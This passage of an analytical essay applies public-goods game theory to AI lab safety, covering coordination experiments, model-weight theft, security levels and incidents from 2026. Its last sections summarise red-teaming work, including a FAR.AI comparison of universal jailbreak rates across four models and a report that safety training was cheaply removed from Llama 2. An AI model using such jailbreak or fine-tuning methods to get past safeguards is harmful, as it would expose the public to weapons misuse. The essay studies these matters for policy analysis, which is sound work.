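((x₁^r + x₂^r + … + xₙ^r) / n)^(1/r).

At r = 1, the formula gives the average effort, which is total effort divided by the number of labs. It approaches the lowest effort as r falls towards minus infinity and the highest as r rises towards infinity. The table uses the efforts of 4, 2 and 1 from the earlier example.

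| r | Joint safety | Gain if A goes from 4 to 5 | Gain if C goes from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity (weakest link) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 1.71 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| 0 (as a limit) | 2.00 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| 1 (average effort) | 2.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2.65 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Infinity (best shot) | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Economists call goods with r below 1 weaker-link and goods with r above 1 better-shot. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, define the terms without this formula. A good is weaker-link if an extra unit from the smallest contributor helps most, and better-shot if an extra unit from the largest contributor helps most. They think these milder forms fit most international problems better than the pure extremes. Their example of a better-shot good is polio vaccine, because Salk's and Sabin's vaccines were both useful although one was presumably better.

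If labs fail independently, joint safety follows a weaker-link rule. When each lab's contribution is its chance of avoiding disaster, the case r = 0 gives the geometric mean of those chances, and joint safety is that mean raised to the power n, the number of labs. Adding a lab raises n, so it adds risk even if the new lab is as careful as the others.

In *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, Cornes and Hartley (2007) study how people contribute under rules of this kind when each divides an income between private spending and the public good. They prove that, under standard assumptions about preferences, weaker-link goods have exactly one equilibrium, whereas pure weakest link has a range of them.

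But when the players are identical and r falls towards minus infinity, the single equilibrium approaches a weakest-link equilibrium that is worse than the best one, and adding players makes it worse still. In one of Cornes and Hartley's examples, players who would spend half their income on the good at the best weakest-link equilibrium spend only a third of their income if there are two of them, and a sixth if there are five.

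The reason is easiest to see with three identical labs. When their efforts are equal, a small increase or cut by one lab changes joint safety by a third as much, whatever the value of r. Under the exact minimum, a cut lowers joint safety by its full amount, which gives each lab a strong incentive not to fall behind. Even the slightest smoothing of the minimum reduces that incentive by two thirds. In the earlier example of three labs that each value safety at 10, the chance of disaster at the best equilibrium was 10%. Under a smooth weaker-link rule, it is 30% at the only equilibrium in which the labs make any effort.

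Free riding, which a pure weakest link rules out, can also return. Arce and Sandler give a small example in which two players each supply zero, one or two units at a cost of 2 per unit. With mild diminishing returns, both players supplying two units is an equilibrium, and each gets a payoff of 4. With stronger diminishing returns, that outcome still pays 4 each, but in the only equilibria one player supplies one unit and the other supplies nothing. The player who supplies the unit gets 1, and the other gets 3.

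Smoothing changes the best-shot results much less. Better-shot goods usually have several equilibria, which differ in who contributes. Cornes and Hartley prove, for one common type of preferences, that once r is large enough each equilibrium has exactly one contributor, and that apart from exact ties these are the same equilibria as under pure best shot.

They also show that a payment can settle who should contribute. Suppose two players each have an income of 8, and a player's payoff is its private spending multiplied by the level of the good. If player 1 is the contributor, it contributes 4, and the payoffs are 16 for player 1 and 32 for player 2. If player 1 instead gives 4 of its income to player 2, the only equilibrium is for player 2 to contribute 6, and the payoffs rise to 24 and 36.

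The independent-failures rule can also be reversed, so that several labs try separate protective measures and one success protects everyone. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) solves this game for two players. Suppose protection is worth 1 to each player, and a measure that works with probability x costs 2x². In equilibrium, each player chooses a 20% chance of success, and both are protected 36% of the time. At the joint optimum, each would choose 33%, and both would be protected 56% of the time. A second attempt is useful here, whereas under pure best shot it would be wasted. If protection is valuable enough relative to its cost, there are also equilibria in which one player guarantees success and the other does nothing.

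### Walls inside the island

Hirshleifer's original example of a weakest-link good was an island whose inhabitants each build part of the sea wall, so whether everyone floods depends on the lowest part. Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that an islander who wants more protection can also build a wall along the inland edge of their own property.

Brooks works this out for a square island with two owners, each holding half. The coast of each half is as long as two sides of the square. An owner who doesn't trust the other can wall off their whole half with three sides' worth of wall and stay dry whatever the neighbour does. If the neighbour then builds along the other coast, the two have built five sides between them, when four would have been enough had they cooperated. Part of the gain from cooperating is then avoiding an unnecessary wall, and some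 protection is possible without cooperation.

Brooks finds that other standard examples also fit the weakest-link rule imperfectly. Wartime convoys left behind ships with engine trouble instead of always moving at the speed of the slowest ship, and the Queen Mary was fast enough to cross most of the Atlantic alone. In the First World War, an enemy could overrun part of a front without the whole front collapsing. These examples suggest that the rule applies to fewer cases than its popularity implies, though they don't affect its mathematics.

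In AI, the equivalent of an inland wall would be a defense against another lab's failure. *Interdependent Defense Games* (Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz, 2012) adds this possibility to Kunreuther and Heal's model by letting an agent's own security block some of the danger that comes from others. A hospital could reduce the harm from AI-assisted hacking by fixing its software, whichever lab's model the hackers used. Nobody could do much to protect themselves from a disaster that kills most people or leaves an AI system in control. Brooks's objection is therefore weakest for the most extreme risks.

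### A test for telling the rules apart

We can find out which rule a risk follows by asking how joint risk would change if the most careful lab made a little more effort while every other lab's effort stayed fixed, and then asking the same about the least careful lab.

| Rule | Most careful lab does more | Least careful lab does more |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | No change | Risk falls |
| Weaker link, including independent failures | Risk falls slightly | Risk falls more |
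| Total effort | Risk falls | Risk falls equally |
| Better shot | Risk falls more | Risk falls slightly |
| Best shot | Risk falls | No change |

A comparison between two labs has to use the same amount of extra effort at each, measured in something like money or staff. If a unit of effort removes 63% of any lab's risk, then for the labs with risks of 1%, 2% and 10%, a unit at the most careful lab lowers joint risk from 12.7% to 12.1%, and a unit at the least careful lab lowers it to 6.5%. If we compared equal cuts in percentage points instead, the two labs would look nearly the same, and the case of independent failures would be mistaken for total effort.

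Ties can also mislead, because if two labs are equally careless under weakest link, improving only one of them changes nothing, and the risk might seem not to depend on the least careful lab. The change must also be small, since under best shot a huge effort could move a careless lab past the leader. Finally, the test assumes attackers' behaviour stays the same, but thieves who can choose their target may move on from a lab that improves.

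Independent failures and weakest link can still be hard to tell apart when one lab is far more dangerous than the rest, because the most careful lab's effort then makes little difference under either rule. It helps to imagine adding another lab as careful as the best existing one, which would raise joint risk under independent failures but leave it unchanged under weakest link.

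## Why labs may settle on low effort even when all would gain from more

Under the weakest-link rule, labs A, B and C could settle at any common level of effort from 0 to 1.4 units, even though all three would prefer 1.4. Which level they reach depends on what each lab expects the others to do.

### A game of matching

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, used a set of payoffs for this situation that has since become standard. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7, which stands for effort. A player who picks k, in a group whose lowest pick is m, earns

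0.6 + 0.2m − 0.1k.

Each step up costs a player 0.1, and everyone gains 0.2 when the group's lowest choice rises by a step. The table gives a player's earnings for three of the seven choices.

| Player's own choice | Lowest choice among the others is 1 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

In every column, the player earns most by matching the lowest choice among the others. It is therefore an equilibrium for everyone to choose the same number, whether 1, 7 or any number in between. At 7 the players earn nearly twice as much as at 1. But choosing 1 guarantees 0.7, while choosing 7 earns only 0.1 if even one other player chooses 1.

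The two labs that could not agree to build a monitoring tool faced a prisoner's dilemma, which is a different problem. Whatever its rival did, each lab did better by not paying, so neither could rely on the other's promise to pay unless someone could enforce it. In the matching game, a lab that expects the others to choose 7 wants to choose 7 as well. An agreement to choose 7 would hold without fines, as long as every lab believed the others would keep it. This is true only if joint safety depends on the lowest effort. When any lab can cause the disaster by itself, labs may gain by cutting back even if they are sure the others won't.

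The matching game requires more trust when there are more players. Moving up a step costs 0.1 and returns 0.2 if everyone else is at least as high, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of that is above one half. In a pair, a player needs to be just over 50% confident that the other will be at least as high. If the others choose independently, a player needs to be 79% confident in each of them in a group of four, and 95% in a group of fifteen.

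### Why the best equilibrium might win

Hirshleifer, like Varian, treated the best equilibrium as the natural outcome. He used the weakest-link rule to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty and nobody can leave the work to others.

There is more reason to expect the best equilibrium when labs move in turn and can see what the others have done. Suppose A chooses first, then B, then C. C will match the lower of the two efforts it sees, up to its stopping point of 1.4. B can work this out, so if A has supplied 1.4, B will too. A can work out both replies, so it starts with 1.4. The lower equilibria disappear because each required a lab to hold back for fear that the others would.

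The order of moves makes no difference under weakest link, because if A moves first and does nothing, A gets no protection whatever B does. A could push the work onto B this way under total effort.

This reasoning holds only if later movers can see earlier movers' efforts and earlier movers cannot reverse them. A lab that hires a large security team, for example, can dismiss it after its rivals have matched it. Each lab must also know roughly how much effort the others are willing to make.

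### When labs do not know each other's costs

Barbieri and Malueg (2011) remove that last assumption in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*. In their model, all players choose their effort at the same time, and each knows its own cost per unit of effort but only the probability distribution of the others' costs. It is always an equilibrium for nobody to make any effort. Every player, whatever its own cost, prefers the same best equilibrium, but even this one provides less of the public good than the players would if they knew each other's costs.

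With known costs, the player with the highest cost sets the level, and the others match it. With private costs, no player can be sure whether someone else has a higher cost and will do less, which would waste part of its own effort. Each player therefore discounts the benefit of extra effort by H, the chance that all the others have lower costs than its own. Where effort in the best equilibrium varies with cost, a player stops when

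(value of another unit) × H = cost of another unit.

In a simple case of the formula, there are two players, and at a safety level of G another unit is worth 1 − G to each. Each player's cost per unit lies between 0 and 1, and the chance that it is below c is √c, so half of all players have a cost below 0.25. A player whose cost is exactly 0.25 would supply 0.75 if it were sure the other would match it. But the other player has only a 50% chance of having a lower cost, so the player supplies 0.5 instead. On average the two players reach a safety level of 0.33, compared with 0.50 if they knew each other's costs.

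Adding a third player with the same odds makes no effort the only equilibrium, although three players who knew each other's costs would reach 0.40 on average. Two others are less likely to both be willing than one is, and each player responds to the others' caution by becoming more cautious. The complete collapse depends on these numbers, but it shows how badly uncertainty can damage a group that has no conflict over whether to cooperate.

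Barbieri and Malueg show that, with two players, both contribute less if one is likely to have higher costs. A lab with a reputation for carelessness could therefore lower a careful rival's effort under weakest link, whereas under total effort the rival would have reason to do more.

Communication helps only if it is detailed enough. Barbieri and Malueg first let each player announce only whether its costs come from a favourable or an unfavourable range. These announcements cannot be trusted, because every player wants to seem willing so that the other will contribute more. If players can instead state their exact costs, honesty is an equilibrium, and they reach the level of effort that the highest-cost player wants. A player who understated its cost might have to accept more effort than it wanted, and one who overstated it might get less safety than it wanted.

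A lab's general statement that it takes safety seriously resembles the first kind of message, and a detailed account of what it would do, and at what cost, resembles the second. The result for detailed messages is fragile because it assumes that the labs will settle on the best equilibrium once they have spoken, and that they are speaking only to each other. A real lab's investors, customers and regulators are also listening, so the lab may not be fully truthful.

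### What people did in experiments

*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* began from the observation that people free ride much less than traditional theory predicts. Harrison and Hirshleifer suggested that this may be partly because a public good does not always depend on the sum of contributions. Their subjects behaved much as the weakest-link and best-shot models predict, especially when they moved in turn, but the weakest-link results came from two-player games, where each player needs to trust only one other person.

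Van Huyck and colleagues found that in groups of 14 to 16, choices fell to the lowest level within a few rounds, while most pairs who kept the same partner reached the highest.

Crawford's (1991) *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* attributes the pattern to strategic uncertainty, players' doubt about what the others will do. Game theorists' usual criteria for ruling out implausible equilibria do not explain it, so Crawford proposes that players adapt to experience. If the lowest choice in the first round is 3, a player who chose 6 earned 0.6 but would have earned 0.9 by choosing 3, and so has reason to choose lower next time. If a more cautious player then chooses 2, the others have reason to lower their choices again. Any one player can lower the group's minimum, but raising it requires everyone at the minimum to choose a higher number.

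Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, tested whether a visible example could stop this decline. They recruited 108 people at the University of Kent, who played for ten rounds at a time in fixed groups, with the same payoffs as in the table above. In some groups of four, everyone chose at once. In others, one player chose first and the other three saw that choice before choosing. This leader was either drawn at random or was whoever chose first. The study also included groups of three, all choosing at once, for comparison. After each round, players learned the lowest choice in their group, but not the full set of choices.

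| Group | Average earnings, all rounds | Average earnings, round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Four players, no leader | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Three players, no leader | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Four players, random leader | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Four players, volunteer leader | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Each player would have earned 1.30 if everyone had chosen 7, and could guarantee 0.70 by choosing 1. Groups of four without a leader averaged slightly less than they would have earned by always choosing 1. Groups with a leader did better, and by the last round they had roughly caught up with the groups of three.

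Followers responded to a good example. When the leader chose 7, they chose 5.5 on average, compared with 3.0 in groups of four without a leader. Part of that gap may exist because leaders chose 7 more often in groups that were already doing well. But there was still a smaller gap, 5.2 against 4.2, in the first round, before the groups had any history. Leaders also helped some failed groups recover. Of the 37 led groups whose lowest choice had been 1 at some point, 12 later reached a minimum of at least 5, while no group without a leader did.

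Cartwright and colleagues mostly blame the remaining failures on the leaders, who chose 7 only about a third of the time. Their caution is understandable, since leaders who chose 7 earned about 0.73 on average, barely more than the 0.70 they could have had for certain and less than their followers earned. Leaders who volunteered did no better than those drawn at random, perhaps because people who believed in setting an example preferred to let someone else do it.

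Having every player choose in turn doesn't solve the problem either, although theory predicts that it should. Cartwright and colleagues cite two experiments in which three players did this. The average choice was about one step higher than when players chose at the same time, but some coordination failure remained.

Speeches have had mixed success in getting players to coordinate. In a 2001 experiment by Weber and colleagues, one player read out a prepared statement urging everyone to coordinate, which worked in groups of two but not in groups of ten. Communication has generally worked better when all the players could send messages, since people tend to ignore a single speaker.

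### What carries over to AI labs

The number of frontier labs falls in the range where these results change from fairly good to poor. Three or four labs would have a much better chance of coordinating than fifteen, but the groups of four without a leader show that small numbers alone don't ensure coordination.

Some safety effort, such as publishing test results or delaying a release, is visible, so a lab could use it to set an example. The Kent experiment gives some reason to think that rivals would respond. It also suggests that few labs would want to go first, especially if a lab that nobody followed would lose customers as well as the time and money it had spent.

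Other effort, such as spending on security, is largely hidden. The players in Kent at least learned the group's lowest choice after every round. AI labs get no such report, and a year without a disaster could mean that every lab was careful or that a careless one was lucky. In an unpublished experiment with groups of ten, summarised by Cartwright and colleagues, a leader's example raised efficiency at once, but the improvement lasted only when players could see the group's lowest choice from earlier rounds.

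The experiments may exaggerate how far effort would fall. Their payoffs give every step the same cost and benefit, so a player who doubts the others has as much reason to abandon the first step as the last. Safety effort, however, probably has diminishing returns. In the earlier example, three labs each value safety at 10 and pay 1 per unit of effort, and each unit removes about 63% of the remaining risk. If both rivals match it, a lab's first small amount of effort is worth ten times its cost, so a 10% chance of a match justifies it. The lab needs a 27% chance of a match to go beyond one unit, a 74% chance to go beyond two, and certainty to reach the best equilibrium of 2.3 units. In this example, mild doubt would lead the labs to give up their last improvements in safety but keep most of their effort.

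The experiments are too favourable in another respect, because no player could profit from being less careful than the rest. AI labs, however, compete for customers. When everyone else chooses 7, a player earns 1.3 by matching them and 0.7 by choosing 1. If choosing 1 also won business worth more than 0.6 from slower and more careful rivals, the player would choose 1 even if it trusted all the others completely, so reassurance could no longer keep everyone at 7. The amount a lab gains by breaking away therefore partly determines whether labs that would all prefer a slower pace can keep to one.

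## Theft of model weights

Weight theft partly resembles a weakest-link problem, because a thief who wants a powerful AI model needs only one copy and can take it from the least secure lab. But thieves also consider what a model can do and the resources an attempt would take, so they do not always target that lab.

### Why one copy is enough

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are a file that anyone with full access can copy. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), explains why this file is so valuable. A rival needs training data, research and a great deal of computing power to build an equally good model from scratch. Training Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. Someone who has the weights needs little more than the computing power to run them, which at the time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments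 of words).

Labs limit misuse by filtering requests and banning users, but these measures work only when people use the model through the lab's own service. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not help much, because a thief can undo this with further training. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) reports that researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2, a Meta model, for a few hundred dollars.

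The lab also cannot take back a stolen model. If the thief sells or publishes it, people no lab would accept as customers can use it against anyone, including labs with perfect security. By early 2024, RAND knew of at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

### A thief who compares labs

Suppose a thief can make one attempt, at a cost of 5, and knows how secure each lab is. The expected gain from attacking a lab is

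(chance of success) × (value of the weights to the thief) − 5.

The table applies this to four labs with invented numbers. Lab D has only an old model that rivals have long overtaken.

| Lab | Value of weights to the thief | Chance of success | Expected gain | Chance at which an attempt stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10% | 5 | 5% |
| B | 80 | 20% | 11 | 6.3% |
| C | 30 | 50% | 10 | 16.7% |
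| D | 5 | 90% | −0.5 | 100% |

The thief attacks B, although C and D are both easier targets. D's weights aren't worth stealing, even though an attempt would almost certainly succeed, and nor are the weights of any model whose developer has already released them openly. So the weakest link, if there is one, is the lab that offers the thief the highest expected gain among those whose models are worth stealing.

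In the last column, labs with better models need better security, which is another departure from the pure rule, under which all labs should make the same effort. If A were only as secure as C needs to be, the thief's expected gain from attacking A would be nearly 12.

### Safer labs and diverted thieves

Now suppose B improves its security slightly, so that an attempt succeeds 18% of the time instead of 20%. The thief's expected gain from attacking B falls to 9.4, so the thief attacks C instead, where the expected gain is 10. B is no longer the target, the thief is slightly worse off, and C faces a 50% chance of losing its weights.

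Whether the public gains depends on what makes a stolen model harmful. If the harm is proportional to the model's value to the thief, expected harm falls by about 6%. Better security at one lab cannot then raise expected harm, as long as an attempt costs the same everywhere, because the thief was already attacking the lab where expected harm was greatest. But suppose the models of A, B and C could all help someone make the same biological weapon. The harm then depends on whether any theft succeeds, and B's improvement has raised the chance of that from 20% to 50%.

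C can send the thief back to B by cutting its own figure from 50% to 46%. If the two labs keep outdoing each other, A eventually becomes the best target and has to join in. The contest ends when no lab is worth stealing from, or when further security would cost a lab more than the benefit it brings. Diversion can therefore raise security where a pure weakest link would let it settle at a low level. The labs might even spend more than they would if they decided jointly, since part of each lab's spending only moves the thief to another lab.

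All this requires the thief to know which lab is more secure. Chan and colleagues study the harder case, in which the attacker and the possible targets choose without seeing each other's decisions. The attacker picks at most one target, weighing damage against cost, while the possible targets decide whether to invest in protection. Chan and colleagues derive the chance of an attack from their model, whereas Kunreuther and Heal had to assume it.

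In Chan and colleagues' model, an attack on one site can spread to others, but a version without spread also shows how the number of labs matters. Suppose a theft costs the lab 100 and gains the thief 100. An attempt costs the thief 5 and succeeds half the time against an unprotected lab, and full protection costs 10. A lab breaks even on protection if its chance of being attacked is 20%, because 20% × 50% × 100 = 10. The thief breaks even on an attempt if the chance that the target is unprotected is 10%, because 10% × 50% × 100 = 5.

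With two labs, the thief has a 20% chance of attacking each one, each lab protects itself 90% of the time, and the chance of a successful theft is 2%. With four labs, the chance of a successful theft is 4%. With six, the thief can't threaten every lab with a 20% chance of attack, because he can attack only one and the chances would add up to 120%. No lab then buys protection, because the thief will probably attack another, and the chance of a successful theft jumps to 50%. The jump is this sudden because the example treats protection as all or nothing. Still, each lab has less reason to fear such a thief when more labs have models worth stealing.

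The most dangerous thieves probably don't face such a limit. Ladish says the most advanced states can break into almost any target, but each attack is expensive and may reveal tools worth millions of dollars, so they have to choose their targets. But RAND stresses that a state can reuse capabilities it has already built many times, so one more attack costs it far less than the full price suggests.

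If the thief has enough resources to attack A, B and C together, the labs fail independently, and the chance that at least one loses its weights is 64%. B's small improvement then lowers this to 63% and makes nobody worse off. Diversion is probably a bigger concern with criminal groups than with a state that treats every frontier lab as a high-priority target.

### How much security a lab buys for itself

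In one version of Varian's model, the chance of failure depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. A lab that keeps its security constant therefore becomes less safe as its weights grow more valuable and thieves work harder to get them.

A simplified contest shows how much a lab will spend to protect its weights. Suppose a theft succeeds only if the thief makes more effort than the lab, each unit of effort costs either side 1, and the thief can see how much effort the lab has made. A thief who values the weights at 60 gives up if the lab makes 60 units of effort, and a lab that would lose 100 from the theft is willing to spend that much. But if a state values the weights at 300, deterring it would cost the lab 300, which is more than the lab could lose, so the lab doesn't try. It may still spend 60 to deter the weaker thief, unless it thinks the state is certain to attack.

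If the theft would also cost the public 10,000, stopping the state would be well worth 300. In this contest, a lab that ignores the public's losses protects itself fully against some attackers and not at all against others, whereas in the earlier examples it made somewhat too little effort against every danger.

RAND's five security levels follow the same logic, since each level is the security a lab needs to withstand one class of attacker. RAND based the levels partly on interviews with 32 experts. The table follows Ladish's plain descriptions of the levels.

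| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Individuals making random attempts |
| SL2 | Opportunists, such as most ransomware gangs |
| SL3 | Well-organised groups without a state behind them |
| SL4 | Most moderately resourced state operations, including those of top states with higher priorities |
| SL5 | Top states that badly want this particular lab's weights |

In February 2024, Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. Ladish thought that companies' own incentives might take them to SL3, and some to SL4, but not to SL5. This is one informed opinion, and an old one, but it fits the contest described above. RAND's experts also disagreed much more about what the strongest attackers can do than about what weaker ones can do, so the uncertainty is greatest at the levels that matter most to the public.

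A lab whose weights are stolen mainly loses its lead over competitors. It therefore has strong reasons to keep the weights from a competitor, or from a state that would pass them to one, but less reason to keep them from an extremist group, which might take none of its customers. The lead also fades faster than the danger. A year-old model may have lost most of its commercial value, yet it can help with a weapon as much as it could on the day of its release. A lab that thinks only of its lead will relax its protection of such a model while it is still dangerous.

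### Why a lab may refuse to reach the highest level alone

Ladish guesses that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and cites RAND's suggestion that the necessary research could take five years. A lab that spent that much while its rivals did not would fall behind, which Ladish calls a "tragedy of the commons".

It would also get less protection than it paid for. Suppose three labs have equally good models and a state attacks all three, with a 50% chance of success at each.

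| Labs with complete protection | Chance that the state obtains a model |
|---|---|
| None | 87.5% |
| One | 75% |
| Two | 50% |
| All three | 0% |

The last lab to protect its weights lowers the state's chance of catching up by four times as much as the first. If only one lab protects its weights, they are safe from theft, but the state still has a 75% chance of catching up using a rival's. Each lab therefore has more reason to invest if it expects the others to, as in Kunreuther and Heal's airline example.

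Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a similar argument to justify changing the company's commitments. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. The current version, in force since July, warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that some of these recommendations used to be unilateral commitments.

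Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections regardless of what its competitors do. These protections combine security controls with safeguards against misuse, and apply to models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also promises ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers, but does not commit to reaching a particular level of security. For the industry, it recommends security roughly equal to SL4 once models can fully automate AI research or replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons. It has made further commitments that apply only if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

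The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it mainly explains why a lab's shareholders would rather not pay for security, and it is convenient for any lab that wants to spend less. In the table, the first lab to protect itself still cuts the risk by 12.5 percentage points, which could be worth far more to the public than the lab's whole security budget. That effort would be worthless only if security were a pure weakest-link good.

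SL4 seems too low for Anthropic's goal. Anthropic wants its industry-wide measures to deny significant help even to teams backed by top states, and according to Ladish that requires SL5 if those states make the lab a priority. This may be partly because Anthropic would set the level by the strongest likely attackers outside a credible safety regime. Labs and governments inside the regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. Such an agreement would reduce the number of thieves as well as strengthen the labs' defences, which makes it more valuable than the table suggests.

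Money and rivalry may not be the only obstacles to protecting model weights. *responsible scaling policy v3*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's announcement, cites RAND as finding that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and will need help from the national security community. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to reach Security Level 5 (SL5). The first version of a technical standard for SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, came out only in 2026. If nobody yet knows how to build SL5, its absence does not prove that labs are free riding, although too little spending on research could be one reason nobody knows.

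### The incidents of October 2026

Two incidents in October 2026 drew attention to security at the leading labs. Cathedral, a months-old security startup, announced that its AI agents had got into some of Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, staff and IT systems, but said the agents never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating what the findings meant for national security. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it had shut off the access the same day and had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the weaknesses.

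In the same month, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged them with trying to intercept private conversations at the company. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had "no indications" that the engineer improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data.

Neither case shows much about how well the weights are protected. A lab can guard its weights far more closely than its sales records, and both companies had reason to play down what happened. The lack of any known theft from these labs is also weak evidence that their weights are secure. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. In 2024, Ladish already expected that some state had stolen weights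 without anyone announcing it.

The OpenAI case is more relevant to the theft of the methods and know-how that make models better, which is the subject of RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). Unlike weights, which a lab can lock away in one file, these insights are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a brief conversation may be enough to pass some of them on. A thief who finds the weights too well guarded may go after the insights instead, so diversion can happen within a single lab as well as between labs. The thief would still have to pay for training, which keeps out most criminals but not a rich state or a competitor.

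### Shared warnings

The weakest-link reading fails most clearly for threat intelligence, which is information about who is attacking and how to recognise them. Suppose three labs each have an independent 30% chance of noticing a new campaign against the industry. A lab that relies on itself gets a warning 30% of the time. If all three share what they find, each gets a warning 66% of the time.

This is close to a total-effort good. If every extra unit of work removes the same share of the remaining chance of missing the campaign, the result depends only on the labs' combined work, and another analyst is equally useful at any of them. Warnings make every lab that receives them harder to rob, so they don't divert thieves to an unprepared rival as better security at a single lab does. Ladish describes a similar benefit from Microsoft, Google and Apple securing their own products, which has made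 everyone who uses those products harder to hack.

Total effort brings back free riding, so the lab with the most to lose would do most of the watching. But here labs can exclude those that don't take part, which they can't do for security in general. Naghizadeh and Liu (2015), in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, prove that no scheme of taxes and rewards can always achieve the best level of security, cover its own costs and keep everyone willing to join, because those who stay out still benefit when others become more secure. They note that such schemes can succeed if the organisers can exclude non-participants.

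Labs can send warnings only to labs that share their own. But this threat is awkward to carry out, because a lab that gets no warnings is easier to steal from. If its model is worth stealing, the labs that excluded it will face the risks from the stolen copy along with everyone else.

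## Misuse of models by their users

Most people who want to misuse an AI model can open an account with the lab that runs it, so they don't need to steal its weights. The lab tries to stop them with safeguards such as refusal training, filters and monitoring. But someone turned away by one lab can try another, so misuse looks like a weakest-link problem.

### Trying the next model

Suppose someone wants help with a weapon that could kill thousands, and four labs have models capable of helping. If this person is patient and nobody notices them, they can try all four models and will get help if any one lab's safeguards fail. A fifth lab with a much weaker model adds nothing to the danger, however careless the lab is, until its model becomes capable enough to help.

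Real attackers have limited patience and can be detected. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, describes their search for a vulnerable model as a race in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). They may find one before they give up, settle for something less severe, or attract enough attention for security staff to catch them.

To calculate the effect of this race, suppose the attacker doesn't know which labs are weak and tries all four in random order. In the last column, the attacker has a 30% chance of giving up or being caught after each refusal.

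| Labs whose safeguards hold | Chance of success if the attacker never stops | Chance of success with a 30% chance of stopping after each refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| One | 100% | 92.5% |
| Two | 100% | 81.5% |
| Three | 100% | 63.3% |
| All four | 0% | 0% |

The middle column is a pure weakest link. The last column follows a milder, weaker-link rule because every careful lab helps a little, although the last lab to fix its safeguards still does over eight times as much good as the first. Careful labs could also report serious attempts to the police or warn one another. If this raised the chance that an attacker stops after each refusal to 60%, the attacker's chance of success against three careful labs and one careless lab would fall from 63% to 41%.

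An attacker who knows which lab is careless will start there and never try the others, so the middle column applies again. Public rankings of safeguards make that lab a little easier to find, but people who trade tips on getting past safeguards probably already know which models are weak. The rankings also embarrass the labs at the bottom.

Some of those people are dangerous. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to get past safeguards, and that Russian cybercriminals have done so too. Groups that train for this seem likely to keep trying after a model first refuses.

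### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence so far on how much labs differ. The July 2026 report for FAR.AI compares four labs' flagship models at the time: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

They assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half asked for specific technical information with little legitimate use, and half openly stated a harmful aim. They then prepared 1,500 jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). They drew 1,000 at random from a large pool of combinations, and an experienced tester put together the other 500.

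A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. Testing every jailbreak on every request would have cost too much, so the team tried each one on eight requests per domain, retested the promising ones on 24 other requests, and used all 72 requests only for those that passed both rounds.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert ones | Average cost of finding one by random search |
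|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure for the two strongest models is a lower bound. It relies on the statistical rule of thumb that after n failures and no successes, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. A longer search without success would have produced a higher bound, so the figure partly reflects how long FAR.AI searched. The true cost could be far higher, and there may be no universal jailbreak of this kind.

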